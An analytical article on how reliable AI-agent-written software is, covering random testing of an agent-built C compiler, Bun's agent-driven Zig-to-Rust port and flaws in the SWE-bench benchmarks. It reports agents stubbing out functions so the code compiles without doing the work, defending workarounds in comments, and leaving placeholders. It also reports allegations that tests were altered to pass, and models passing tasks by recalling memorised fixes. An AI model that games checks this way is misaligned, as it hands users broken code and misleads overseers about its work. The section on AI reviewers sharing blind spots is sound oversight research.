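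The two tools have found serious faults in compilers written by people. By 2011 Yang and colleagues had used Csmith to report more than 325 bugs in mainstream compilers, and every compiler they tested had silently miscompiled valid programs. Application developers later ran into some of the same bugs independently, so the faults also affect real programs. The researchers concluded that fixed test suites, the usual way to test a compiler, are not enough because they contain too few unusual combinations of features. RISE GCC Fuzz CI, a project that continuously tests GCC with Csmith and YARPGen, still finds bugs that GCC's own large test suite misses.

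### From 14 failures in 101 to none in 200,000

A user of the new compiler tested it with both generators and reported on its issue tracker that it had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) wrote on his website on 2 March that these results made him curious about how wrong the compiler really was.

Regehr ran YARPGen in a loop. Whenever the compiler compiled a program incorrectly, he used a tool to shrink the program to a few lines that still failed. He gave those lines to another coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, and told it to fix the bug and add a test for it. Codex had GCC and LLVM, the other leading open-source compiler system, for comparison, but no other guidance. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs produced no miscompilation. Regehr then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs, again without a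 miscompilation.

| Generator | Miscompiled before the fixes | 95% interval | Miscompiled after 11 fixes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | 14 of 101 (13.9%) | 8% to 22% | 0 of about 200,000 | 0.0015% |
| YARPGen | 5 of 101 (5.0%) | 2% to 11% | 0 of about 200,000 | 0.0015% |

The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3/200,000, which is 0.0015%, or about one program in 67,000. Even if the original Csmith rate was only 8%, the fixes reduced it more than 5,000-fold.

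The rule's assumptions hold better here than in most tests of agent-written code. The generators produced new programs for the final runs, and Regehr reports no further fixes between those runs. The Csmith result is stronger evidence because all 11 fixes came from YARPGen failures, so Csmith was a hidden test of Codex's work. The YARPGen bound is slightly optimistic because Regehr kept fixing bugs until a run had no failures.

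The first row shows that the 99% score on test suites was weak evidence of reliability. The agents could run those suites and kept working until nearly everything passed, yet the compiler failed on about one in seven unfamiliar programs. Human-written compilers have done much better. When Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through several years of GCC and LLVM releases, the GCC releases miscompiled between 0.005% and 0.043% of them. Most LLVM releases stayed below 1%, though one reached 7.5%. The comparison is rough, because Csmith has changed since then and 101 programs are a small sample, but these limitations can't explain a failure rate more than 300 times that of GCC's worst release.

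### Why eleven fixes is a small number

A failure rate can't tell us how many separate bugs caused the failures. According to *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020), one bug may affect 1% of test programs, another 0.01% and a third 0.0001%. The 14 Csmith failures could have come from 14 bugs or from two or three.

Eleven fixes were enough for YARPGen, and the same fixes dealt with Csmith. This suggests that the compiler had failed on new tests because of some mistakes in a sound general design, where one fix removes a whole class of failures. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the agents had fitted the compiler so closely to its original tests that it could never handle C in general. If they had built it up from special cases that suited those tests, each fix would have helped with only a few programs, the next batch would have failed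 for new reasons, and the repairs would have started to interfere with each other.

One of Regehr's shrunken programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The answer, ignoring the remainder, is 1,119,164,001, but the compiled program got it wrong. The number being divided fits into 32 bits only if the type excludes negative values. According to Codex's summaries of the fixes, the compiler treated such numbers as if they also fit into the signed type, which stops at 2,147,483,647, and used a shortcut for division that fails above that limit. That fault would cause this error. Ten of the 11 summaries concern the size or sign of whole numbers.

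Regehr calls these surface-level mistakes, the kind people make if they write a compiler without reading the standard carefully. He doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC, and recalls perhaps one or two in the early days of Clang, LLVM's C compiler. Yang and colleagues did find similar errors in Ubuntu's patched version of GCC and in the unproved parts of CompCert, a compiler whose core has a machine-checked proof. Human programmers therefore also get C's number rules wrong, though a serious compiler team would normally have caught these errors long before release.

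Regehr had half expected Codex's patches to make the compiler more chaotic, and was impressed that they didn't. Carlini had struggled with fixes that broke other features, but his agents were attempting much larger changes, while Regehr gave Codex small, exact examples of each fault. Codex went badly wrong once, when a shortened test program no longer had a single correct meaning and so wasn't a valid test. Regehr noticed and discarded the work. He didn't review the successful fixes, and he doesn't report rebuilding Linux or rerunning the original test suites with the repaired compiler, so the fixes could have broken something that neither generator tests.

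### What the generators can't see

The 0.0015% bound applies only to the kinds of program that Csmith and YARPGen write. When Yang and colleagues described Csmith in 2011, its programs had no text strings, floating-point numbers, recursion, function pointers or requests for memory at run time. According to Livinskii and colleagues, the version of YARPGen that Regehr later used produced no function calls, no pointer arithmetic and only very limited loops. Ordinary C programs use these features heavily. Both tools also write only valid programs, so they could not have revealed that the compiler accepts invalid ones, and neither tool measures speed.

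Testing can also miss rare bugs. If a bug affects one generated program in a million, a test run of 200,000 programs has an 82% chance of missing it.

Much longer runs don't solve this problem. In 2019 Regehr ran a million Csmith programs through LLVM overnight without a crash or a miscompilation. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate on Csmith programs was below 0.0003%. Even-Mendoza and colleagues then relaxed some of the restrictions that Csmith uses to keep its programs valid, and screened out the invalid ones afterwards. The relaxed version found seven new miscompilation bugs that intensive testing with ordinary Csmith had missed: five in GCC, one in LLVM and one in Microsoft's compiler. Csmith normally wraps each arithmetic operation in a safety check, for example, so its programs rarely contain the bare operations that some compiler optimizations apply to.

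Livinskii and colleagues conclude that a generator's own biases cause it to stop finding bugs even when the compiler still has many. A different generator can immediately start finding them again. Regehr expects that the repaired compiler still has basic bugs that his two tools can't find.

### Two compiler experts' verdicts

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the source code two weeks before Regehr published his results. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", such as a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He was impressed that the agents had kept the design coherent across so many parts. But he thought several design choices were aimed at passing tests, and predicted that the compiler would not generalize well beyond its test suite.

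The version that Anthropic released failed on 14 of 101 unfamiliar programs, which supports that prediction. Regehr's later runs are evidence against a stronger reading, that the design itself was the obstacle, because a few local repairs were enough for a large class of programs. Lattner could still be right about the design as a whole. He complained that some design choices were made to pass the tests instead of to build general abstractions, and tests with random programs check only whether the compiler's output is right, not how well its parts are designed.

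Regehr thinks that many programmers couldn't write a compiler this capable in six months. He recalls that George Necula expected to spend two weeks on a program that reads C and was still fixing bugs a year later. But he also says that for people who work on production compilers, the agents' compiler "isn't even a useful prototype". The first judgement compares the agents with a typical programmer starting from nothing, while the second compares their compiler with GCC and LLVM, which have had decades of work and use. Someone choosing a compiler today would need the second comparison, and GCC is much better on both speed and correctness.

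### Compilers in the training data

The most common objection to the experiment is that the model had already seen the solution in its training data. InfoQ quotes one critic as saying that the agents had learned from "the same code they were asked to reproduce". Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. In software, the term usually means that the programmers haven't studied the original, which nobody can say of a model trained on public code.

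Lattner has no doubt that LLVM and GCC are in the training data, and writes that Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. He sees nothing wrong with that, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. He also mentions reports that some of the compiler's standard files closely resemble existing ones. The veteran reviewer in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* also suspected copying, but he searched for a selection of the code's comments and found no matches. That is weak evidence against copying, because Claude could easily have reworded the comments while translating the code.

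Anything the agents borrowed from existing compilers doesn't make theirs less reliable. The 11 basic errors suggest that they didn't copy GCC faithfully, since a faithful copy would have been much more reliable. Remembering existing compilers also can't have been enough by itself, because GCC and LLVM had been public for many years when Anthropic trained Opus 4.5, and that model's compiler couldn't build a single large project.

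The objection is stronger against using this case to predict how agents will do on other software. C has a detailed written standard, public test suites, decades of textbooks, and several open-source compilers that a model can learn from. One of those compilers was also available to locate the agents' mistakes. Lattner argues that current agents do best when success is this easy to check. A company that wants a new billing system usually has an incomplete specification and no second system that already gives the right answers. A team porting its own program to another language is in a much better position, because it can check the new version against the old one.

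## Bun's million-line port from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, mostly on servers and programmers' own computers. It also installs libraries, runs tests, and combines many source files into a few that a browser can load. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how agents translated the whole program from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

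Sumner has an interest in the result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the company's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. The fullest account of the port comes from the company that sells the model. But the code is public and people download Bun more than 22 million times a month, so outsiders can check much of what he says.

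For almost any input, the correct behavior for the port is whatever the Zig version does. Bun also had a large test suite before the agents started. The team had written the tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and they use Bun from the outside, so they don't depend on the language Bun is written in. The agents didn't choose these tests, but they could read and run them, so none were hidden.

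### Why change the language

A program must release each piece of memory when it has finished using it. If it doesn't, it leaks memory and its memory use slowly grows. If it releases memory too early and then uses it again, it may crash or corrupt data. Bun is prone to both mistakes because it combines JavaScript, which cleans up its own objects automatically, with Zig, in which programmers must write code to clean up the rest wherever needed.

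In Rust, cleanup code runs automatically when a value goes out of use, and the compiler rejects most code that would use memory after freeing it. A planning document from Bun's repository, quoted on the Rust users' forum in *TWiR quote of the week*, covers 108 bugs, about 88 of them in Zig code. It estimates that 75 would not have compiled in a language with these features.

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it by hand, working on nothing else. He says the team would never have done that, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time.

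### Eleven days in May

Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Other agents worked out how long each stored piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust often requires the programmer to state, and recorded the results in a second document. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

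For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two more looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner wanted to leave improvements for later and start with a close translation that kept Bun's architecture, so that people who knew the Zig version would still recognise the code.

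About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to undo each other's work. They were sharing one copy of the code and using commands that set aside or discard every unsaved change in it. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies of the code, 16 to each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of that code worked yet.

The next job was to get the code to compile. Sumner wanted to split it into about 100 parts that Rust could compile separately, but many of the parts had circular dependencies. Once agents had removed these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents were too literal about the instruction to make everything compile, and replaced difficult functions with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any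 workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and reports that both habits stopped within a few hours.

At least one placeholder survived the port. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 and noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, which was 2,048 in the Zig version. The smaller value cut the number of long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit and crashed.

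Agents then worked through the test suite, cutting the number of failing test files from 972 in the first run on Bun's test servers to 23 two days later. Sumner merged the port on 14 May. It added 1,009,272 lines, compared with 535,496 lines of Zig, though the Zig figure leaves out comments. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000, or 16 cents a line, compared with about 20 cents a line for Carlini's C compiler.

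Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he generally changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He was unusually well qualified to supervise them because he had written the original program. He was also free to abandon the attempt. On 5 May he was still saying on Hacker News that the code might never become part of Bun, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Nobody knows how many other teams have tried such a port and given up.

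### What the full pass proves

On Linux the suite ran 60,624 tests and made nearly 1.39 million individual checks. The port passed on all six platforms: Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

Techzine reports that critics complain some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement doesn't rule this out, since a changed test is neither skipped nor deleted. But there can be good reasons to change a test. One test had Bun read a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep and passed only if Bun returned an error. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. The sensible fix is to nest the file more deeply. To settle the complaint, someone would have to check whether each changed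 test is now easier to pass, and neither Sumner nor Techzine reports such a check.

The build log that Sumner published shows the whole test suite passing on all six platforms in at least three builds. Later, four test builds in a row had failures on every platform. The next one passed and was merged, so the merged version had only one clean run. Agents were still tidying the code, so they had probably broken something and repaired it, but some of Bun's tests also depend on timing and can fail by chance.

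Even many clean runs wouldn't be enough to estimate Bun's failure rate, because the agents kept editing until the tests passed, as did the agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler. But the port should be less likely than the compiler to fail on unfamiliar inputs. The compiler agents had to invent a design, which can fit the tests too closely, whereas Bun's agents had working code to translate and reviewers comparing the two versions. Their mistakes are more likely to be small differences in behavior, scattered through the parts of Bun that the suite tests lightly or not at all.

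Sumner also reports that version 1.4.0, the first in Rust, fixes 128 bugs reproducible in the last Zig version, and that the port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. The two counts aren't equally complete. Users had spent years finding bugs in the Zig version, but when Sumner published his count, the Rust version was eight weeks old and available to most people only as a canary, a preview build for early testers.

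### A line that disappeared

Sumner explains several of the 19 regressions in detail, including one that shows how a fault can get past more than a million checks.

An assertion is a line of code that checks something the programmer believes is true and stops the program if it is false. Programmers often keep assertions in debug builds, which they use during development, and strip them from the faster release builds that users get.

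Bun includes a development server that updates a web page as soon as the programmer edits its code. One line in the Zig version called a function, `insertStale`, that adds a file to the server's record of what to update, and asserted that the function had returned the expected position. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so Zig evaluates its argument in every build, and the file is always added.

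The agents translated this line almost word for word, using Rust's `debug_assert!`. In a release build, the compiler removes the assertion and the call inside it, so the server no longer added the file. Live updates then failed with an error message for some projects that used React, a library for building web pages.

The Rust compiler accepted the line because it is valid Rust. To a reviewer comparing the two versions, it would have looked like a faithful translation. Any test on a debug build would have passed, because the call still happens there. To catch the fault, a test had to run a release build, serve a React project in a particular way, change the right file, and check that the page updated. The suite passed, so presumably none of its runs did all of this.

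According to Sumner, most of the regressions came from code like this, which looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In another case, Bun had to read text stored in two-byte units from data with an odd number of bytes. The Zig code ignored the extra byte, but the Rust function that replaced it stopped the program.

### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley created Zig and leads its development. The day after Sumner's post appeared, Kelley (2026) admitted in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that he hadn't thought the technology could do such a port. He is not neutral, since he had fallen out with Sumner and Bun's donations of $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation had stopped after the acquisition, but his main argument doesn't depend on this history.

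Kelley points out that Sumner justified the port with a long list of bugs in the Zig version, all of which the test suite had missed. Sumner then relied on the same suite to justify merging a million lines that, in Kelley's words, nobody had reviewed. The suite's failure to catch the old bugs is a reason to doubt that it would catch new ones.

The test suite didn't have to catch every bug, because Sumner was also relying on Rust's compiler. Tests are good at finding functions that return the wrong answer in ordinary use, but poor at finding memory errors that need an unlucky sequence of events. The compiler is good at finding many of those memory errors, though it can't check whether Bun does what it is supposed to do. Sumner wrote that a change of this size could not avoid regressions altogether.

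Kelley is right that this leaves faults that the compiler accepts and the suite doesn't test for, such as the lost call to `insertStale`. The suite's record with the Zig version is a reason to expect more, since it shows that much of Bun's behaviour is untested.

He is nearly right about review as well. Agents reviewed every line, and Sumner writes that he read a lot of the code, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side. But at 200 lines an hour, the rate used earlier for careful reading, a person reading day and night for all 11 days would have covered about 5% of the code.

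Kelley also argues that teams get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them, whatever the language. Since the merge, the Bun team has put the Rust code through 11 rounds of security review by an Anthropic tool and improved its detection of memory leaks. It has also set up continuous fuzzing of every parser in Bun, and Sumner reports about 100 billion runs, which led to around 15 proposed fixes. Much of this work would have improved the Zig version too.

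The two men disagree about how much fuzzing Bun did before the port. Sumner says the team fuzzed the functions Bun offers to JavaScript programs around the clock. Kelley says the team told him on calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. They may have different periods in mind, and neither offers records. If Kelley is right, comparing the old and new versions makes Rust look better than it should, because part of the improvement comes from testing that the Zig version never had.

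Sumner does give one example where Rust itself seems to have helped. Each time a program used Bun to bundle a project, the Zig version leaked about 3 MB. After 2,000 bundles it was using 6,745 MB, compared with 609 MB for the Rust version. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but never merged the fix, partly because it was hard to be confident in it without automatic cleanup.

### Undefined behaviour in code marked safe

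Rust's compiler can't verify everything, so the language lets programmers mark a block of code `unsafe` and take responsibility for it. They may leave a function unmarked only if no caller can use it to cause undefined behaviour, meaning an operation for which the language sets no rules. The program may crash afterwards, corrupt its data, or appear to work.

Within days of the merge, someone reported on Bun's issue tracker that the port broke this rule. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* explains the example in the report, which uses `PathString`, Bun's type for file paths. A `PathString` stores the address of some text but doesn't keep that text in memory. The example program creates a `PathString`, frees the text, and then reads it through the old address. Rust is designed largely to prevent this mistake, but the compiler accepted the program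 because an `unsafe` block inside `PathString` hid the connection between the address and the text.

In *Bun Rust rewrite*, a Hacker News discussion of the report, one programmer called the report misleading. He argued that wrongly marked functions are a normal stage in translating from a language without Rust's rules, and would matter only if Bun released the code in that state. Others answered that every merge produces a canary build, so people could already install the code. One also thought the port had made things worse than in Zig by presenting a risky function as safe.

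The report proved that a caller could trigger the fault, but not that any code in Bun did so. The finding was still serious, because the team had moved to Rust for the compiler's guarantees, and those hold for the rest of the program only if the `unsafe` code follows Rust's safety rules. According to a summary also titled *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the proposed fix was to mark the function `unsafe`, which warns callers but makes the function no harder to misuse.

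The team fixed other problems in the same week. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a summary of that week's changes, lists 36 security problems but doesn't separate those inherited from Zig from those the port created. The team also began running parts of the code under Miri, a tool that executes Rust programs step by step and reports undefined behaviour. Miri helped with a serious fault in one of Bun's basic data structures. According to the Rust project's documentation, Miri examines only the runs it is given and can't show that code is free of undefined behaviour.

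On 21 May the team published Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which agents had produced. It counts 13,365 `unsafe` blocks and estimates that about 9,300 could become ordinary safe code. The other roughly 4,000 would have to stay unsafe, often because Bun calls libraries written in C or C++. The audit also lists safe functions that are "wrong today" and ranks them first for repair. Seven weeks later Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of the word `unsafe`, so the team had removed few by then.

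An `unsafe` block isn't itself a fault, and none of the Zig version had Rust's checks. Sumner says the blocks now take up about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Someone looking for memory errors can start with those lines and the code around them, which is much less to read than the whole program.

### Two reviewers with the same training

People could read only a little of the port, so its quality depended heavily on agents reviewing other agents' work. Sumner shows that this review found real faults. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection, then immediately freed the memory that described the connection. The library finishes closing a little later, so it would have used that memory after Bun had freed it, then freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewing agent spotted the problem from the change alone.

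Sumner doesn't report how many faults the reviewers missed, or how often one caught something the other had overlooked, which determines how useful a second reviewer is. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of faults. Only 1% of faults get past both if their misses are independent, but 10% do if they always miss the same ones, in which case the second reviewer is useless. More generally, if each misses a share *q* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*). With *q* at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of faults, more than five times the share they would miss if their misses were independent.

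Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program is the classic warning against assuming that versions fail independently. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, reports that two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the average rate of 0.0007, the 351 possible pairs would have produced at most about 351 × 0.0007² × 1,000,000, or 172, such inputs. The actual number was over seven times as high, even though different people at two universities had written the programs.

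Language models seem to have the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion, and also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own.

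Neither group studied agents reviewing translated code, so their figures can't be used to estimate how many faults Bun's reviewers all missed. But the same model, rather than similar ones, wrote and reviewed Bun's code. Using separate sessions with different instructions keeps the author's reasoning from influencing a reviewer, though it can't correct a mistake about Rust that the model learned in training.

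The known regressions fit this pattern, but when code looks identical in two languages and means different things, the difference is hard for anyone to spot by eye. Human reviewers might well have missed the `debug_assert!` fault too, so the regressions can't show how much the shared training mattered.

The Bun team could test this by planting known faults in a sample of the port and counting how many each of three pairs of reviewers misses: two Claude reviewers, Claude and another company's model, and Claude and an experienced Rust programmer. Given what Kim and colleagues found, the second pair might do only slightly better than the first.

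The compiler, the tests and Miri are better checks on Claude's code than another copy of Claude because they don't share its training. If Claude is wrong about how long some data must stay in memory, the compiler will usually reject the code, even if another copy of Claude would accept it. The team used many checks of this kind. But Claude also carried out the security reviews and writes the fixes for bugs that fuzzing finds, so a blind spot in the model could affect several stages at once. People review those fixes before merging them.

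### The port in use

Prisma (2026), a company that makes database tools, was among the first to depend on the Rust version. Its hosting service pauses customers' programs when they are idle and wakes them when someone visits. On the Zig version, a program that woke up could keep trying to use database connections that had died during the pause, leaving its requests waiting forever. The last Zig version also used too much memory, passing 900 MB after about 96 reads of the same stored file in a test. In that test, the Rust canary, a pre-release build, peaked at around 118 MB over 4,096 reads. The connection problem also went away, and Prisma launched its public beta on the canary.

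Prisma's tests are good evidence that the Rust version fixed two faults that mattered to a real business, which is all Prisma claims. We can't infer much from them about which version is more reliable overall. Prisma chose these tests because the Zig version had failed them, so the Rust version could hardly have done worse. A fair comparison would also test features that worked in the Zig version.

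Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Willison checked his own installed copy and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it. Sumner writes that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Claude Code has so many users that people would have noticed if the port were badly broken. But they all run the same program, which uses Bun in much the same way each time, so a summer without widely noticed problems in Claude Code is weak evidence that the port works for a web server or a program that relies on some rarely used part of Bun.

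Anthropic could publish much better evidence by comparing the number of crashes per million sessions just before and just after 17 June, which would measure reliability directly. It collects enough data from users' machines to report startup times before and after the switch. The Bun team has since reported that Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5% with version 1.4, which the team attributes to changes in memory handling and garbage collection, but neither startup times nor processor use measures reliability.

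Bun released the stable version 1.4 on 20 August (Bun, 2026). The release notes describe an agent that continuously compares the canary's output with that of the last Zig version and of Node.js, the program that Bun aims to replace. This is differential testing, which can cover inputs that nobody thought to put in a test. The Bun team doesn't say how many inputs the agent has tried or how often the outputs differed. With those numbers, and inputs taken from real use, readers could estimate how often the port behaves differently from the original.

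Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September and fixed 202 issues, which isn't unusual for Bun. daily.dev's *Bun v1.3.4* reports 194 fixes in that Zig release, though its *Bun v1.3.14* reports only 92 in the last Zig version. The more telling figure is that the Bun team labels at least 15 of the 202 issues as regressions from version 1.4.0. Network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less gave up too early, some downloads were cut off before the end, and Bun on Macs couldn't find certain addresses on private company networks.

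These are ordinary features, and the faults reached users despite the 60,000 tests, the agents' reviews and three months of canary builds. It is unclear how many of them came from the port. At least one had another cause. An update to JavaScriptCore, the separate engine that runs JavaScript inside Bun, broke programs that converted a list containing itself into text. Since the last Zig release, the team had also rewritten Bun's support for two versions of HTTP and added many features, and these changes may have caused other faults. There is no matching count of regressions from an earlier big Zig release, so we can't say whether 15 is high for Bun.

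The Bun team released version 1.4.2 a day later, partly to fix two regressions introduced in 1.4.1. Neither came from the port. As the team keeps changing the Rust code, it will become harder to tell the port's bugs from those introduced by everyday development. The best way to judge the translation's accuracy is to compare the version merged on 14 May with the Zig code it replaced.

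## What SWE-bench scores and time horizons say about reliability

Cursor, Anthropic and Bun's team each reported on a single project they chose themselves. In a benchmark, someone else chooses several hundred tasks, and failures count toward the score. From 2024, AI companies routinely announced new models with a score on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Another popular measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Both measures are based on success rates, so readers may take them for reliability figures.

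### From a bug report to a score

Each SWE-bench problem began as a real issue, a bug report or request that someone posted about one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer fixed it, and the project's maintainers merged the fix. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood just before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.

The harness then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, so they catch regressions. A patch has to pass every test in both groups. The tests are hidden from the agent.

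One problem comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django checked that usernames contained only permitted characters, but accepted a name with a line break at the end. The human fix changed the same symbol in two checking patterns, one for plain English letters and one for other alphabets. A good test submits a name that ends in a line break and checks that Django rejects it.

A passing patch is useful evidence that the agent understood the bug, but the repair may still be incomplete. If the tests covered only the English pattern, a patch that fixed just that one would pass. A maintainer also might not want the code. The tasks are small too. In a sample of three projects that METR studied, the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, so a high score is weak evidence of how reliable an agent is when it writes 100,000 lines.

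Companies haven't always tested their models on the same problems. The research organisation Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that don't run dependably on its computers, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems, and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that passes 75% of 477 problems could score from 71.6% to 76.2% on the full set, so a gap of a point or two between companies means little.

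### Tests that reject correct patches

The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, had many faulty problems. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three people checking each, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems had caused the slowdown.

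OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. It covered the 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked anything they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. In one, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests required a function called `get_annotation`. An agent that solved the problem but gave the function another name failed. Another 26 tested features that weren't in the issue. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one. The other seven had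 various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and that is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the problems. Even so, it is well above Epoch AI's estimated error rate of 5% to 10%. An agent that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best models scored 80.9%, which left very little room to measure further improvement.

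This audit was designed to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lax make a problem easy to pass, and the reviewers never saw problems that o3 passed every time. So the audit shows that scores understated what agents could do on some problems, but it can't show how many passing patches were wrong.

### Answers that models had already seen

SWE-bench's tests are hidden, but the human fixes have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every problem in the set, with up to 15 turns to elicit memorized details. Given only the ID number of the Django username problem, Gemini 3 Flash described the bug and wrote out the change to both patterns. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes in detail.

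Memory of this kind can let an agent pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the option from Django's release notes.

OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. The evidence for exposure is strong, but OpenAI didn't measure how much of any score came from memory, and a model that can recite a fix when pressed might have been able to work it out anyway. Even so, the doubt makes the scores weaker evidence of reliability, because nobody can be sure that these hidden tests cover problems the agent hasn't already seen.

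### SWE-bench Pro and patches that pass too easily

OpenAI recommended that companies switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider set of projects. Within eight months the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI reported a second audit and withdrew the recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter checked each task's instructions, its tests and some attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks in detail, running code where necessary, and a researcher decided which were broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

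These counts of broken tasks are hard to reconcile with the scores. A pass rate of 80.3% means 587 of 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even if only 200 are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Some tests may require details that a strong model can guess, and models may have memorized some fixes, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. Other tests are too weak to catch a bad patch.

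The audit did look for weak tests. The engineers identified them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69), while the agents and researcher put the figure at 4.1% (30). If all of those tasks had passed an incomplete fix, they would have added between four and nine points to a model's score. The real effect could be smaller, because correct patches also pass weak tests, or larger, because the filter may have missed weak tests that nobody then reviewed. The audit didn't measure how often agents passed with incorrect patches, which would require someone to read the patches, because OpenAI counted only faulty tasks.

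### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 patches that agents had written for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes. They weren't told who had written it, and the set included 47 of the original human fixes alongside the agents' patches. The projects had merged all 47 years before. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might recognise an old fix or guess from the style that a model had written a patch.

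The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, even though that code had already been accepted, which shows how much depends on the reviewer. METR therefore divided every agent's merge rate by 0.68. An agent whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Scores based on maintainers' verdicts averaged 24 percentage points lower than scores based on tests. Without the adjustment, maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the passing patches. The baseline is uncertain because it is 68% of only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, though even a baseline of 54% would leave a clear gap.

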